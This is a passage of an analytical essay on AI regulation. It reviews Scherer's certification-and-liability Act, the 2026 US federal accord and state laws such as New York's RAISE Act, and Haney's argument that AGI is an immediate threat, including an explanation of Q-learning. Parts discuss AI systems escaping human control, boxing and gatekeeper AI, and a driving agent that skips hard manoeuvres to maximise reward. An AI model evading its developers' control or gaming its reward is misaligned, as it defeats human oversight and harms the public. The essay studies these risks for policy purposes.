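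Scherer discusses existential risk briefly, mostly reporting other people's warnings, and doesn't estimate its probability. A growing number of academics and entrepreneurs feared that a self-improving system would resist all attempts to govern it. Scherer writes that if such systems prove to be more than a theoretical possibility, legal measures would have to be in place beforehand to keep them controllable, aligned with the public interest, or both. But "one need not accept the plausibility of such existential risk scenarios" to see that control will become a problem. He points to the "flash crash" of 2010, when interactions between automated trading programs had massive economic effects in a remarkably short time. Such programs trade too fast for a person to intervene. Bad trades are at least theoretically reversible, but Scherer warns that mistakes in other industries may not be.

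The argument gives a legislator who shares Calo's doubts about extinction a reason to support regulation. It is weaker as evidence for the larger danger, because the flash crash shows that fast automated systems can do damage before their operators react, but not that a system could permanently escape everyone's control. A law that deals adequately with trading errors might be far too weak for a machine that nobody can stop.

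Scherer then explains why it is hard for government to step in while a system is still in development. AI research can be *discreet*, because it needs little visible infrastructure, so officials may not know that it is happening. It can be *diffuse*, with people who are far apart working on the same component. Scherer found that on one day in April 2015, nine users from at least four countries had made nineteen changes to scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. Research can also be *discrete*, with different people designing the components at different times without coordinating. They may never learn what system their work ends up in. It can also be *opaque*. Mechanics understand how a car's roughly 30,000 parts work together, but much commercial software is secret and hard to reverse-engineer.

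These features cause problems for courts as well as regulators. Someone who wrote a component years before an accident, for an unrelated purpose, can plausibly say the accident was unforeseeable. A company that dislikes one country's rules can move its research to another.

Scherer nevertheless thought regulation could work. Courts already divide responsibility among the makers of car parts, and a legislature can require companies to disclose how their systems work. He also noticed that AI research was moving into large, visible companies such as Google, which bought the British firm DeepMind for $500 million in 2014. If computing power proved crucial, Scherer wrote, only national governments and large corporations might be able to build strong AI for many years. This qualifies his remark about people contributing to AI from a train station.

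The same trend made him doubt that McGinnis's grants for friendly AI would be enough, because private spending would far exceed any likely government programme. Publishing safety research also changes nothing unless something pushes developers to use it, and Scherer wanted the law to do that.

### Legislatures, agencies and courts

Scherer believed he was the first scholar to ask which part of government is best equipped to regulate AI. Because legislatures answer to voters, he wants them to decide questions of value, such as how much public risk is acceptable and whether some military or police work should always stay in human hands. But legislators rarely have technical knowledge or the time to acquire it. After the 2012 elections, for example, the Democrats' congressional campaign committee recommended that new members spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls. Scherer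 therefore proposes that legislators delegate the details and oversee the work through budgets, hearings and the power to take back what they delegated.

Scherer means the national legislature. In a footnote, he predicts that a single state's law would have little effect on AI as a whole, because research is so spread out and easy to move that each state could reach only a small fraction of it. He also thinks a treaty is unlikely unless countries already have their own regulations or strongly agree that AI poses a global catastrophic risk.

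Agencies can employ specialists, concentrate on one industry, conduct their own investigations and make rules before anyone is hurt. A legislature can also shield an agency's leaders from political pressure, though this gives the public less say over what they do. Scherer acknowledges that AI weakens these advantages. The few people who understand a new technology can earn more in industry. The dominant methods of AI research have changed repeatedly, so experts on current systems may misjudge later ones. An agency also becomes less flexible once the legislature has fixed its structure, and federal rulemaking is so slow that an agency may issue a rule only after the product has caused harm or become obsolete.

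Courts are best at establishing what happened in a particular accident and who was responsible. Lawyers can force a company to hand over information about its designs, which is especially valuable when nobody knows why a system failed. But judges and juries concentrate on the feature that caused the injury and largely ignore the product's benefits to everyone else, which Scherer thinks encourages them to exaggerate new dangers. Courts also have to wait for someone to sue, and a state's highest court may take years to settle the rule. Even the choice between negligence and strict liability is uncertain, because it may depend on whether a court regards an AI system as a service or a product.

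Plaintiffs' lawyers choose cases that are likely to pay, so they might sue over self-driving cars and overlook a less visible but more dangerous system. In a technical case, each side can usually find a qualified expert to support it, and a jury may not be able to tell which expert represents mainstream science.

Scherer concludes that legislatures should set the aims, an agency should judge whether systems are safe, and courts should settle individual claims. John Danaher, an Irish legal scholar who discussed a draft of the article in 2015 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, found "nothing too dramatic" in the part about legislatures, since they have the same role in almost all regulation. He also warned that staff might move back and forth between the agency and the companies it regulates. Scherer's own doubts about agencies are more damaging, because the agency's main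 task would be to judge the safety of new AI systems, and he fears it would struggle to recruit the necessary expertise and keep it current.

### The Artificial Intelligence Development Act

Scherer outlines a statute, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, that would put this division of work into law. Its stated aim is to make AI safe, secure and controllable by people, with goals that match human interests. The Act would create an independent agency led by a board of governors, appointed by the executive with the legislature's approval. The board would write the rules, hold public hearings and define AI. The legislature would have to ratify the definition, because it determines which products the agency can regulate.

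A company that wanted a certificate would first test its system under the agency's rules, in a closed environment so that a mistake could not affect the outside world. Scherer suggests that the rules might forbid testing on networked computers, robots, systems with access to a 3-D printer, or systems above a certain level of computing power. Strict liability would not apply to tests that followed the rules, which would encourage companies to test before they sell. But if a system escaped during such a test, the people it harmed would presumably have to prove negligence.

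The company would then give the agency the system's complete source code, the test results, a description of the hardware and software used in the tests, and any other information relevant to safety. Agency staff would run their own tests and apply published standards, which might cover the risk of physical harm, the alignment of the system's goals and the means of keeping it under human control. They could certify a system for only some uses, and new versions of a certified system would go through a shorter review.

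A certificate would be voluntary, but companies would want one because it would limit their liability in lawsuits. Someone injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. If the system had no certificate, every company that developed, distributed, sold or operated it would be strictly liable, jointly and severally, so the injured person could collect the full damages from any of them. That company could then sue the others for their shares.

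The protection would end where someone changed the system. If the parties disagreed about whether a product still matched its certified version, a judge would hold a pretrial hearing to find the point at which it departed from that version. Companies responsible up to that point would remain under the negligence rule, and the rest would face strict liability. After every successful negligence suit over the design of a certified system, the agency would have to publish a report like those the National Transportation Safety Board writes after air accidents.

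Scherer adds a compensation fund, financed by agency fees or by Congress, for people who won a claim over a certified system but could not collect because every company involved was insolvent. He also exempts programs already in commercial operation twelve months before the Act became law, though the agency could set up a separate procedure to review existing systems that might endanger the public.

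### How a $10 million claim would work

Suppose a warehouse robot crushes a visiting driver, whose losses come to $10 million. One firm designed the robot's software, another built the robot and a third ran the warehouse. A court assigns 50 per cent of the responsibility to the designer, 30 per cent to the builder and 20 per cent to the warehouse operator. The designer is bankrupt and has no insurance.

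If the robot is certified and the driver cannot prove that anyone was careless, he gets nothing, even from the fund, which pays only people who have won their case. If he proves that all three firms were careless, the result depends on whether liability for certified systems is joint and several, which Scherer doesn't specify. American states differ on this for ordinary negligence. If each firm owes only its own share, the driver collects $3 million from the builder and $2 million from the warehouse. He loses the designer's $5 million, and the fund does not replace it because two of the firms can still pay.

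If the robot is uncertified, the driver only has to show that the robot caused his injury. He can then collect the whole $10 million from either the builder or the warehouse. If the builder pays, it can recover the warehouse's $2 million share, but it may have to pay most or all of the designer's $5 million share itself.

| The robot | The firms | What the driver collects |
|---|---|---|
| Certified, no negligence proved | Designer bankrupt | Nothing |
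| Certified, all three negligent, each owing its own share | Designer bankrupt | $5 million |
| Certified, all three negligent, joint and several liability | Designer bankrupt | $10 million |
| Certified, all three negligent | All bankrupt, with no assets | $10 million, from the fund |
| Uncertified | Designer bankrupt | $10 million |
| Uncertified | All bankrupt, with no assets | Nothing |

Where each firm owes only its own share, the driver does better if all three firms fail than if only the designer does. A legislature could fix this by letting the fund cover any share that a victim cannot collect. The result in the first row would be harder to fix. Certification takes compensation away from people who cannot prove carelessness, although Scherer says his system would ensure compensation for victims. There could be many such people, because by his own account learning systems may behave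 in ways their designers could not foresee.

### Would the Act prevent the worst harms?

Certification is voluntary, so firms would seek it only if it were worth the cost. Suppose the robot has a one in 100 chance each year of causing a $10 million injury. Under strict liability, the firms would pay an average of $100,000 a year in damages. If victims could prove negligence in a quarter of cases, certification would cut this to $25,000. The firms would therefore pay up to $75,000 a year for certification, ignoring any advantage it gave them with customers. If testing and disclosure cost more than that, they would go without it and remain strictly liable.

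A firm with almost no assets has even less reason to apply for certification, because it could not pay damages under either rule. Scherer's joint and several liability partly solves this. A wealthy retailer that sold the firm's uncertified software might have to pay the full damages, so it would have good reason to examine the software carefully or insist on a certificate. This pressure from business partners disappears if the firm has no partners with money, or if it gives its software away and nobody can trace it.

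Liability gives companies much too weak an incentive to prevent a very large harm. Imagine a company worth $50 billion whose system has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm to society is $1 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $50 million. A company that considered only its own finances would not spend $100 million to remove the danger, even though the public would gain ten times that amount. Making suppliers and customers liable too helps only if their assets are also enormous. If a disaster left no working courts, nobody could collect damages. The compensation fund would not be large enough either, since the agency would keep only enough money for the claims it anticipated.

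Scherer had warned that ex post regulation might fail where an AI system poses a catastrophic risk, and the warning applies to his own Act. The agency could refuse to certify a dangerous system, but it could not stop a company from selling or running it. Scherer withheld that power because he feared that an agency able to ban AI systems would stifle innovation. His conclusion describes a stricter alternative based on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps a drug off the market until it has passed several phases of testing. He concedes that such an approach "might be necessary" if AI truly poses a catastrophic risk. The choice between the two therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which Scherer leaves his readers to judge.

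Danaher thought the proposal clever and probably better than nothing, but he said it neglected the problems Scherer had described so well. Joint and several liability gives everyone involved in a commercial product a reason to seek certification, but a scattered network of developers may not be planning a commercial product. Danaher also asked how an agency could certify a system as safe if it might act in unforeseen ways. Strict liability can compensate people harmed by unexpected behavior, but an agency certifying a system has to predict that such behavior won't be too dangerous. He concluded that anyone convinced that AI is an existential threat was unlikely to see much value in such regulation.

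Scherer has a reasonable answer to the first criticism if large companies continue to build the most powerful systems. The second is harder to answer. The agency could limit a certificate to uses it had examined, but tests in a closed environment may reveal little about how a learning system will behave after months of real-world use. Certification could still catch known faults, as it does in other industries.

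Scherer said he wanted to start a conversation, and he listed several other options. The government could require companies to insure their AI systems, so that insurers would put a price on the risk. The law could treat an AI system as a legal person that can own assets and be sued, much as a corporation can. Legislatures could pass "AI sunshine laws" requiring companies to publish their code and specifications, in the hope that the public would spot the dangers.

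### American law at the end of 2026

Congress has not passed anything like Scherer's Act. For the most capable models, the United States relies largely on voluntary commitments, informal federal pressure over releases, and state laws requiring companies to disclose information.

The voluntary commitments belong to an accord the White House launched on September 29, 2026. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the launch. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

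The companies' pledges had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Reuters gave the details in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which ran in The Jerusalem Post. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It must also announce by then how it will introduce internal controls, including ones to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. But as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

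Scherer's certification is also voluntary, but it gives certified companies protection in court and makes uncertified ones strictly liable. The accord does neither. It also lets each company hire its own auditor, whereas Scherer wanted government specialists to test the systems. However, the accord is already in place and covers six of the most important companies, which Scherer's proposal never achieved.

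The federal government has used a power that Scherer's agency would lack, the power to keep AI models off the market. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that provided for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most capable models before release and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on July 1. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited for official approval before releasing the model widely.

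Adam Conner, a technology-policy specialist, gives this account in the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do, because other companies now know what may happen if they refuse a request. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and the article is openly hostile to Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The events support both accounts, though one forced withdrawal and one delayed launch are too few to show how the government would treat the next model.

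The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights saw the same tension in the order. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, it reads the disclaimer as a rejection of "an FDA for AI", but finds that the order also provides for a government benchmark that a mandatory system would need, one that measures when a model has become dangerous.

This arrangement resembles the FDA-style alternative that Scherer set aside, but lacks the legal foundation he thought essential. He wanted a legislature to set the purposes of any AI regulation, and an agency to take public comments and publish its standards so that companies could read them before applying for a certificate. The 2026 framework, however, was still secret when Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.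 The public cannot tell what a model must do to win approval under the current system.

Its legality is also doubtful. The administration would have needed authority from an existing or new statute to impose mandatory licensing, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. The export rules also may not fit Anthropic's models, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The government could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) was to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

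California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced AI models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. It gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules.

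The RAISE Act applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All developers of such models must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, which must be either death or serious injury to more than fifty people or over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), one way a model could cause such harm is by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which Scherer would call a loss of local control.

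These state laws resemble Scherer's sunshine laws more than anything else in his article. They require companies to disclose how they manage risk but not to publish their code, and New York exempts the incident reports from its public records law. They don't require a government expert to find a model safe before a company can release it.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's attorney general, who announced a special AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026), can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the original bill set these limits at $10 million and $30 million. California's penalties stop at $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1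 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Under Scherer's Act, the driver's injury could have cost the maker of an uncertified robot ten times as much as that penalty.

Scherer's prediction that a single state could do little may be too pessimistic. He imagined states regulating research that could easily move elsewhere, but the New York and California laws cover companies according to their revenue and the size of their models, and a large company may not want to give up customers in either state. The federal government may be a greater threat to these laws. An executive order of December 11, 2025, told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Even if the state laws survive, their penalties do not compensate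 people injured by the companies' systems, who must still rely mainly on ordinary tort law.

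## Why did Brian Haney call artificial general intelligence an immediate threat?

Brian Haney thought that a certifying agency like Scherer's did not deal with the most dangerous systems. In the abstract he posted with his article, Haney called AGI "the greatest existential threat humanity faces". He did not have a Terminator-like robot in mind. He feared software built with deep reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train a neural network, a program loosely modeled on the brain. He never sets out his case formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

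1. Information technology improves exponentially, so AGI may be much closer than people think.
2. Deep reinforcement learning is a completely general technique and the clearest path to AGI.
3. An AGI would soon improve its own software faster than any human programmer could.
4. Anyone with an internet connection can already download the software that such systems use, including software for controlling weapons.
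5. AGI is therefore an immediate threat.

Haney's premises concern what an AGI could do and who could build one. To conclude that AGI is a threat, he also needs a reason to expect that an AGI, or someone controlling it, would do harm. He mostly relies on human misuse. He expects attackers to use learning programs against computer networks, and he says that an AGI could destroy life on Earth, as humans with nuclear weapons can.

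### Exponential growth

The first premise is Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, holds that basic measures of information technology, such as the price and performance of computers, follow a predictable exponential curve. Haney's main example is Moore's law, which he states as processing power doubling every eighteen months. He adds that people create more than five quintillion bytes of data every two days, as much as they created from the dawn of civilisation until 2003. He gives 2029, Kurzweil's date, as the earliest estimate for AGI, and cites Tegmark for the claim that most experts expect it around 2047.

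If processing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows about 160-fold between 2018 and 2029, and about 660,000-fold by 2047. If it doubles every two years, it grows about 45-fold and 23,000-fold over the same periods. Neither rate shows when AGI will arrive unless we also know how much computing AGI needs and what program to run. To fill this gap, Haney relies mainly on the opinions of Kurzweil, Bostrom and Tegmark, who already took the prospect seriously. He reports the dissent of Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who thought scientific progress too irregular for such forecasts and doubted that AGI would arrive this century, but he doesn't answer it. He also acknowledges that Tegmark considered it uncertain whether people would ever build AGI.

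The history of the board game Go better supports the idea that AI can arrive earlier than experts expect. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo, which combined deep reinforcement learning with a search through possible moves, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, recalls that experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away. This is one case, in a game with fixed rules, but specialists badly underestimated the speed of progress in their own field.

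### How a program learns from reward

Haney says his article is the first in legal scholarship to engage with the formal models behind AI, and he spends several pages on them. The basic model is the Markov decision process, which he had used to argue against Calo. In this model, the *agent* is the program that makes the choices, a *state* is a situation it can face, and a *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Haney compares a policy to a person's character, since a greedy person routinely chooses whatever pays the most.

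Suppose a delivery robot has time for only one delivery. It can drop off a small parcel where it stands for a reward of 1, or drive to the next street, one step away, and deliver a large parcel for a reward of 2. The designer chooses a *discount factor*, written γ, between 0 and 1, and the robot multiplies a reward by γ for every step it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, the large parcel is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the robot should drive on. If γ is 0.4, the large parcel is worth only 0.8, so the robot should deliver the small one. With γ at 0.9, the robot would travel up to six steps for the large parcel, which would be worth about 1.06 at that distance.

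The *value function* gives the total discounted reward that a policy can expect from a given state:

*V*<sup>π</sup>(*s*) = E[*R*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) + γ*R*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + γ<sup>2</sup>*R*(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + …]

Here π is the policy, *s* is the starting state and E is the average over random outcomes. For the robot, the policy of driving on has a value of 1.8 and that of delivering at once has a value of 1. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value.

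Comparing every policy over its whole future soon becomes impractical, so researchers break the calculation into single steps. They write *Q*<sup>∗</sup>(*s*, *a*) for the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then making the best choice every time afterwards. The Bellman equation links this number to the values in the next state:

*Q*<sup>∗</sup>(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + γ max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*<sup>∗</sup>(*s*′, *a*′)]

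An action is worth its immediate reward *r*, plus the discounted value of the best action *a*′ in the next state *s*′. Driving on earns the robot no immediate reward, and the best action in the next street is worth 2, so the equation again gives 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

A method called Q-learning finds these values by trial and error. The robot starts with a table in which every estimate is 0. The first time it drives on, it gets no reward and the estimates for the next street are still 0, so the estimate for driving on stays at 0. Then it delivers the large parcel and records a value of 2. On its next trip, it can raise the estimate for driving on to 1.8. Programmers also make such a program act at random some of the time, because a robot that delivered the small parcel first and then always chose the action with the highest estimate would never find the large one.

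### The deep Q-network

A table works for two streets, but one for a video game would be far too large. A single frame from an Atari console has 33,600 pixels in up to 128 colours, so the number of possible frames has more than 70,000 digits. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, whose layers of simple units multiply their inputs by adjustable weights. The network produces an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*; θ) ≈ *Q*<sup>∗</sup>(*s*, *a*), where θ stands for all the weights. The researchers called this a deep Q-network, or DQN. Haney credits the breakthrough to Google, but the paper came from DeepMind, which Google bought only the following year.

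The network takes the last four frames as input and estimates the value of each possible joystick move. The program usually makes the move with the highest estimate, then stores the frames, the move, the reward and the frames that followed. To train the network, the program draws a random batch of these stored experiences and calculates a target value for each move with the Bellman equation, using the network's current estimates for the next state. It then adjusts the network's weights to bring the original estimates closer to these targets. Drawing old experiences at random, a technique called experience replay, helps because consecutive frames are so similar that learning from them in order can leave the network stuck with a poor strategy.

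Mnih and colleagues used the same design and settings for seven games. Their program beat all previous approaches on six and a human expert on three. It received only the screen, the score, the possible moves and a signal that the game had ended, which made it much more general than a chess program with human knowledge written into it.

### What the mathematics establishes

The formulas define the best policy given the states, actions, rewards and discount factor. Like the Markov decision process they're based on, they don't show that a machine can find that policy in the real world.

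Haney writes that Q-learning continues until its values converge on the optimal ones. This is reasonable for a small problem whose values are stored in a table, provided the program tries every action often enough. It is much less certain with neural networks. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists assuming that convergence carries over from tables to networks as a common pitfall. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 1995 example by the computer scientist Leemon Baird that had only six states. The program approximated its values, updated them from its own estimates and learned from behavior that differed from the policy it was evaluating, and its weights grew without limit.

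Experience replay reduces this instability in practice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that a DQN converges under certain conditions, one of which is that the network can represent the true values. But *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) still describes the theory of Q-learning with approximation as incomplete. Haney's equations therefore can't establish his second premise, and the evidence has to come from what trained systems can do. The incomplete theory doesn't refute him, because engineers often build things that work before anyone can prove why.

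Haney quotes Tegmark's remark that deep reinforcement learning is "a completely general technique". AGI in Haney's sense would have to accomplish any goal, and a general technique does not necessarily produce a machine that can. People can use the same technique to train one program for Pong and another for Space Invaders, but neither program has to be able to do anything else. Even within one game, Plaat explains, a program that reaches a new and different level may forget how to play an earlier one. A later program, Agent57, beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari collection, but Plaat points out that these are mostly games of reflex, in which the reward follows soon after the action.

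Haney nevertheless picked a technique that turned out to matter. Reinforcement learning became one part of the training of general systems, alongside the huge amounts of text from which language models learn. Two later chapters of Bista's textbook cover its use in language models, including models that reason through problems.

A driving experiment that Haney cites shows most clearly how learning in the real world differs from learning a game. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a small electric car to stay in its lane, which they describe as the first time a deep reinforcement learning agent had driven a real car. The car practised on a 250-metre stretch of road, and its reward was the distance it travelled before a safety driver took over. The driver then returned it to the lane for another attempt. If other drivers wanted to use the road, the team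 could cancel the attempt so that the program did not learn from it. The car learned quickly, but it learned only one task. Haney describes reinforcement learning as needing neither data nor human supervision, yet the car needed a person to supervise it and the Atari program trained on ten million frames.

Kendall and colleagues also noticed that a car rewarded for distance might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, because it could travel further without them. This is a small-scale example of misalignment. Haney could have used the same mathematics to explain why a much more capable machine might be dangerous, as Russell did with his coffee-fetching robot. He doesn't, so his formulas explain how a program learns but not why an AGI would threaten anyone.

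### Self-improvement and free software

Haney says that AGI agents will "rapidly" gain the ability to improve their own software more efficiently than any human. He supports this with Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and with the observation that AI systems that match people at a task have often surpassed the best of them soon afterwards. The premise is almost true by definition, because a machine that can accomplish any goal can also write better software. The definition doesn't settle how fast the improvements would come or whether each would be harder to find than the last. The DQN is little help with these questions, because training changed its weights but Mnih and his colleagues chose the network's design and learning method themselves.

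The claim about free software is more alarming and has less support. Haney writes that deep reinforcement learning systems can already control "missiles, rockets, cars, and aircraft", and that everyone with internet access therefore has potential access to the world's most sophisticated weapons control systems. One of the sources he cites is an American patent whose inventors include Jeff Bezos, but the patent is no evidence that deep reinforcement learning can fly a rocket. Cowing (2015), in *Who Invented The Space Barge?*, identifies it as Blue Origin's patent on landing rockets at sea, with a priority date of June 2009, more than four years before the Atari paper. The abstract in SpaceRef's *Blue Origin Patent Application* (2011) describes a booster that falls back tail first, restarts its engines and lands on a floating platform.

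For the claim that the software is free, Haney cites OpenAI's introductory documentation on deep reinforcement learning and the installation page for TensorFlow, a general-purpose machine learning library. These are useful tools, but they don't include a missile, sensors or a trained guidance program. Haney (2020) offered firmer evidence two years later, reporting in the abstract of *Applied Artificial Intelligence in Modern Warfare and National Security Policy* that Chinese researchers had published open-source code in 2019 for missile systems that use deep reinforcement learning. Such code lowers one barrier for an attacker, but it is for a weapon that uses narrow AI, which can be an immediate danger even if AGI is not.

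### Three problems for regulators

Haney then turns to three problems that he thinks any adequate regulation must solve. He calls the first the competition problem. If American regulators oversee the companies developing AGI, he argues, they will stifle innovation and let China or Russia build it first. Whoever builds AGI may gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. His example is finance, where traders already use DQN programs that choose whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. An AGI might manipulate markets well enough to make its owner extraordinarily rich in a short time, and the owner could become a central authority before the public noticed. Regulators therefore have to balance companies' freedom to innovate against public security.

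The "lone-wolf" problem is that one person might build AGI. Haney says that AI research requires only a personal computer, and he compares a possible breakthrough to the papers Albert Einstein published in 1905. He also cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, though a much smaller group at Los Alamos created the atomic bomb. He wants regulators to have technology that can identify and stop a lone developer.

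The Manhattan Project is a poor example here, because the scientists at Los Alamos could not have made a bomb without the industrial effort behind them, and that effort would have given a government looking for such a project plenty of evidence. Haney himself describes Google, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft as some of the biggest players in AI, and he reports the view that regulators could know of most people capable of building AGI. A lone developer is a more plausible danger after someone else has done the expensive work, because one person can copy or misuse a finished system. Reducing that danger would require protecting the system rather than watching everyone who owns a computer.

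His third problem is control. He divides it into two versions, using the economists' distinction between a principal, who wants a job done, and an agent, who does it. In the human version, the principal is a company or government and the agents are its researchers, who might use what they learn for their own gain or to harm others. In the machine version, the principal is the human creator and the agent is the AGI, which the creator may be unable to control. Haney mentions Bostrom's suggestion of "boxing" an AGI by limiting its access to information. He also mentions Tegmark's "Gatekeeper AI", a superintelligence whose goal is to prevent the creation of another while interfering as little as possible.

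Treating both versions together is useful because a remedy for one can make the other worse. A company that designs an AGI to obey its operators perfectly solves the machine problem but gives a dishonest operator a very powerful tool. A machine that refuses harmful orders limits what a dishonest operator can do, but may be harder for an honest operator to correct.

### An AGI to regulate other AGIs

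Haney suggests that self-regulating AGI might solve all three problems. Developers would program an AGI with values that match its creator's, and it would regulate other AI. He considers it a major benefit that public regulators could stay "relatively in the dark" about how the technology works.

He admits that people would need to contain the regulating AGI so that it did not become a "unified power with control over humans", and to ensure that no other AI could overpower it. Containing the regulator raises the original problem of how to control an AGI, and if people could solve that, they would have much less need for the regulator. Keeping it ahead of every rival requires it to be the most powerful system in existence, which makes a failure to contain it as dangerous as possible.

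Other difficulties follow from his own list. Giving an AGI its creator's values is no protection if the creator is the dishonest researcher or the lone developer he warns about. The regulator can't prevent the first AGI from causing a disaster, because the regulator is itself an AGI that somebody must first build safely. Rival governments would have little reason to accept supervision by a machine with American values.

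The legal source Haney cites for the idea gives little support to the benefit he claims. In *Nudging Robots*, Guihot, Matthew and Suzor (2017) wrote that AI already caused enough concrete problems to deserve attention even if the existential concerns never came true. They wanted public regulators to take part in the industries concerned and gather information about them. They argued that regulators must have "sufficient knowledge and understanding" of what they regulate to classify its risks. An official who knew little about an AGI could not tell whether it was regulating other AIs properly.

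### Urgency without a law

Haney's article gave 2029 and 2047 as dates when the harm might arrive. These were eleven and twenty-nine years away when he first posted it, so the threat was not immediate in the ordinary sense. His claim makes more sense as a point about preparation. Legislatures and agencies work slowly, so they may have to start long before a danger arrives, especially if it would leave no chance to correct a mistake. This argument works without an exact date, but anyone making it needs to give some idea of what lawmakers should do first.

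Haney wants urgent action against AGI, but he also fears that oversight would slow American companies down. These positions are consistent only if regulators can make AGI safer without causing the United States to lose the race to build it, and he doesn't explain how they could. If nobody can control an AGI, an American one is as dangerous as a Chinese one, and there is a strong case for slowing everyone down. If its owner can control it, the main danger is the power it gives that owner, and who builds it first matters a great deal. Haney raises both possibilities, which support opposite policies, without saying which he considers more likely.

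A defender could reply that a country with a comfortable lead has time to work on safety. But its companies may do that work only under the kind of oversight that Haney fears. A race can also encourage carelessness. MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military* summarises an argument by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) that talk of an American race with China to AGI may be self-fulfilling because it makes cutting corners on safety seem legitimate. By 2020 Haney was writing that the United States had already fallen behind in military technology and that its government was "sitting on the sidelines".

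In his conclusion, Haney draws a paradox from a line the physicist Richard Feynman wrote on his blackboard, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Haney infers that humanity must understand AGI to control it but cannot understand it until somebody has created it. Taken literally, this would make any safety rule written beforehand useless, including those he hopes regulators will design. But people can partly understand something they cannot create. Meteorologists understand a good deal about hurricanes without being able to make one, and researchers can study how existing programs exploit badly written rewards before anyone builds an AGI.

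Haney doesn't propose a statute. He says that regulators "will need to design a framework" for the problems he identifies, but not who would have to report to them, what systems they could inspect or when they could stop a project. Scherer's draft Act has an agency, a testing procedure and rules for lawsuits, so a critic can work out where it would fail. The problems Haney identifies are more useful as tests for other people's proposals. Scherer's Act does fairly well on competition, since companies could sell uncertified systems and accept strict liability, but it would do little to stop a lone developer with no assets.

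## Which of these scholars' factual claims have held up?

All four authors wrote before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so they had to argue about machines nobody had built yet. Events have since tested many of their claims, some much more thoroughly than others. AI's abilities have grown very fast, but no AI catastrophe had occurred by December 2026.

The absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence for the dismissive view. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, so even someone who accepted that estimate would have expected humanity to survive 2026.

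### A path to general intelligence

Calo wrote that there was "simply no path" to machine intelligence that rivals people's in every domain, and that nothing in the research pointed towards fully modelling even a lower mammal. In June 2017, a few months before his essay came out, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design on which developers built the large language models of the 2020s. A single model can translate French, write computer code and explain a legal doctrine, which makes it AGI by the low standard in Calo's footnote.

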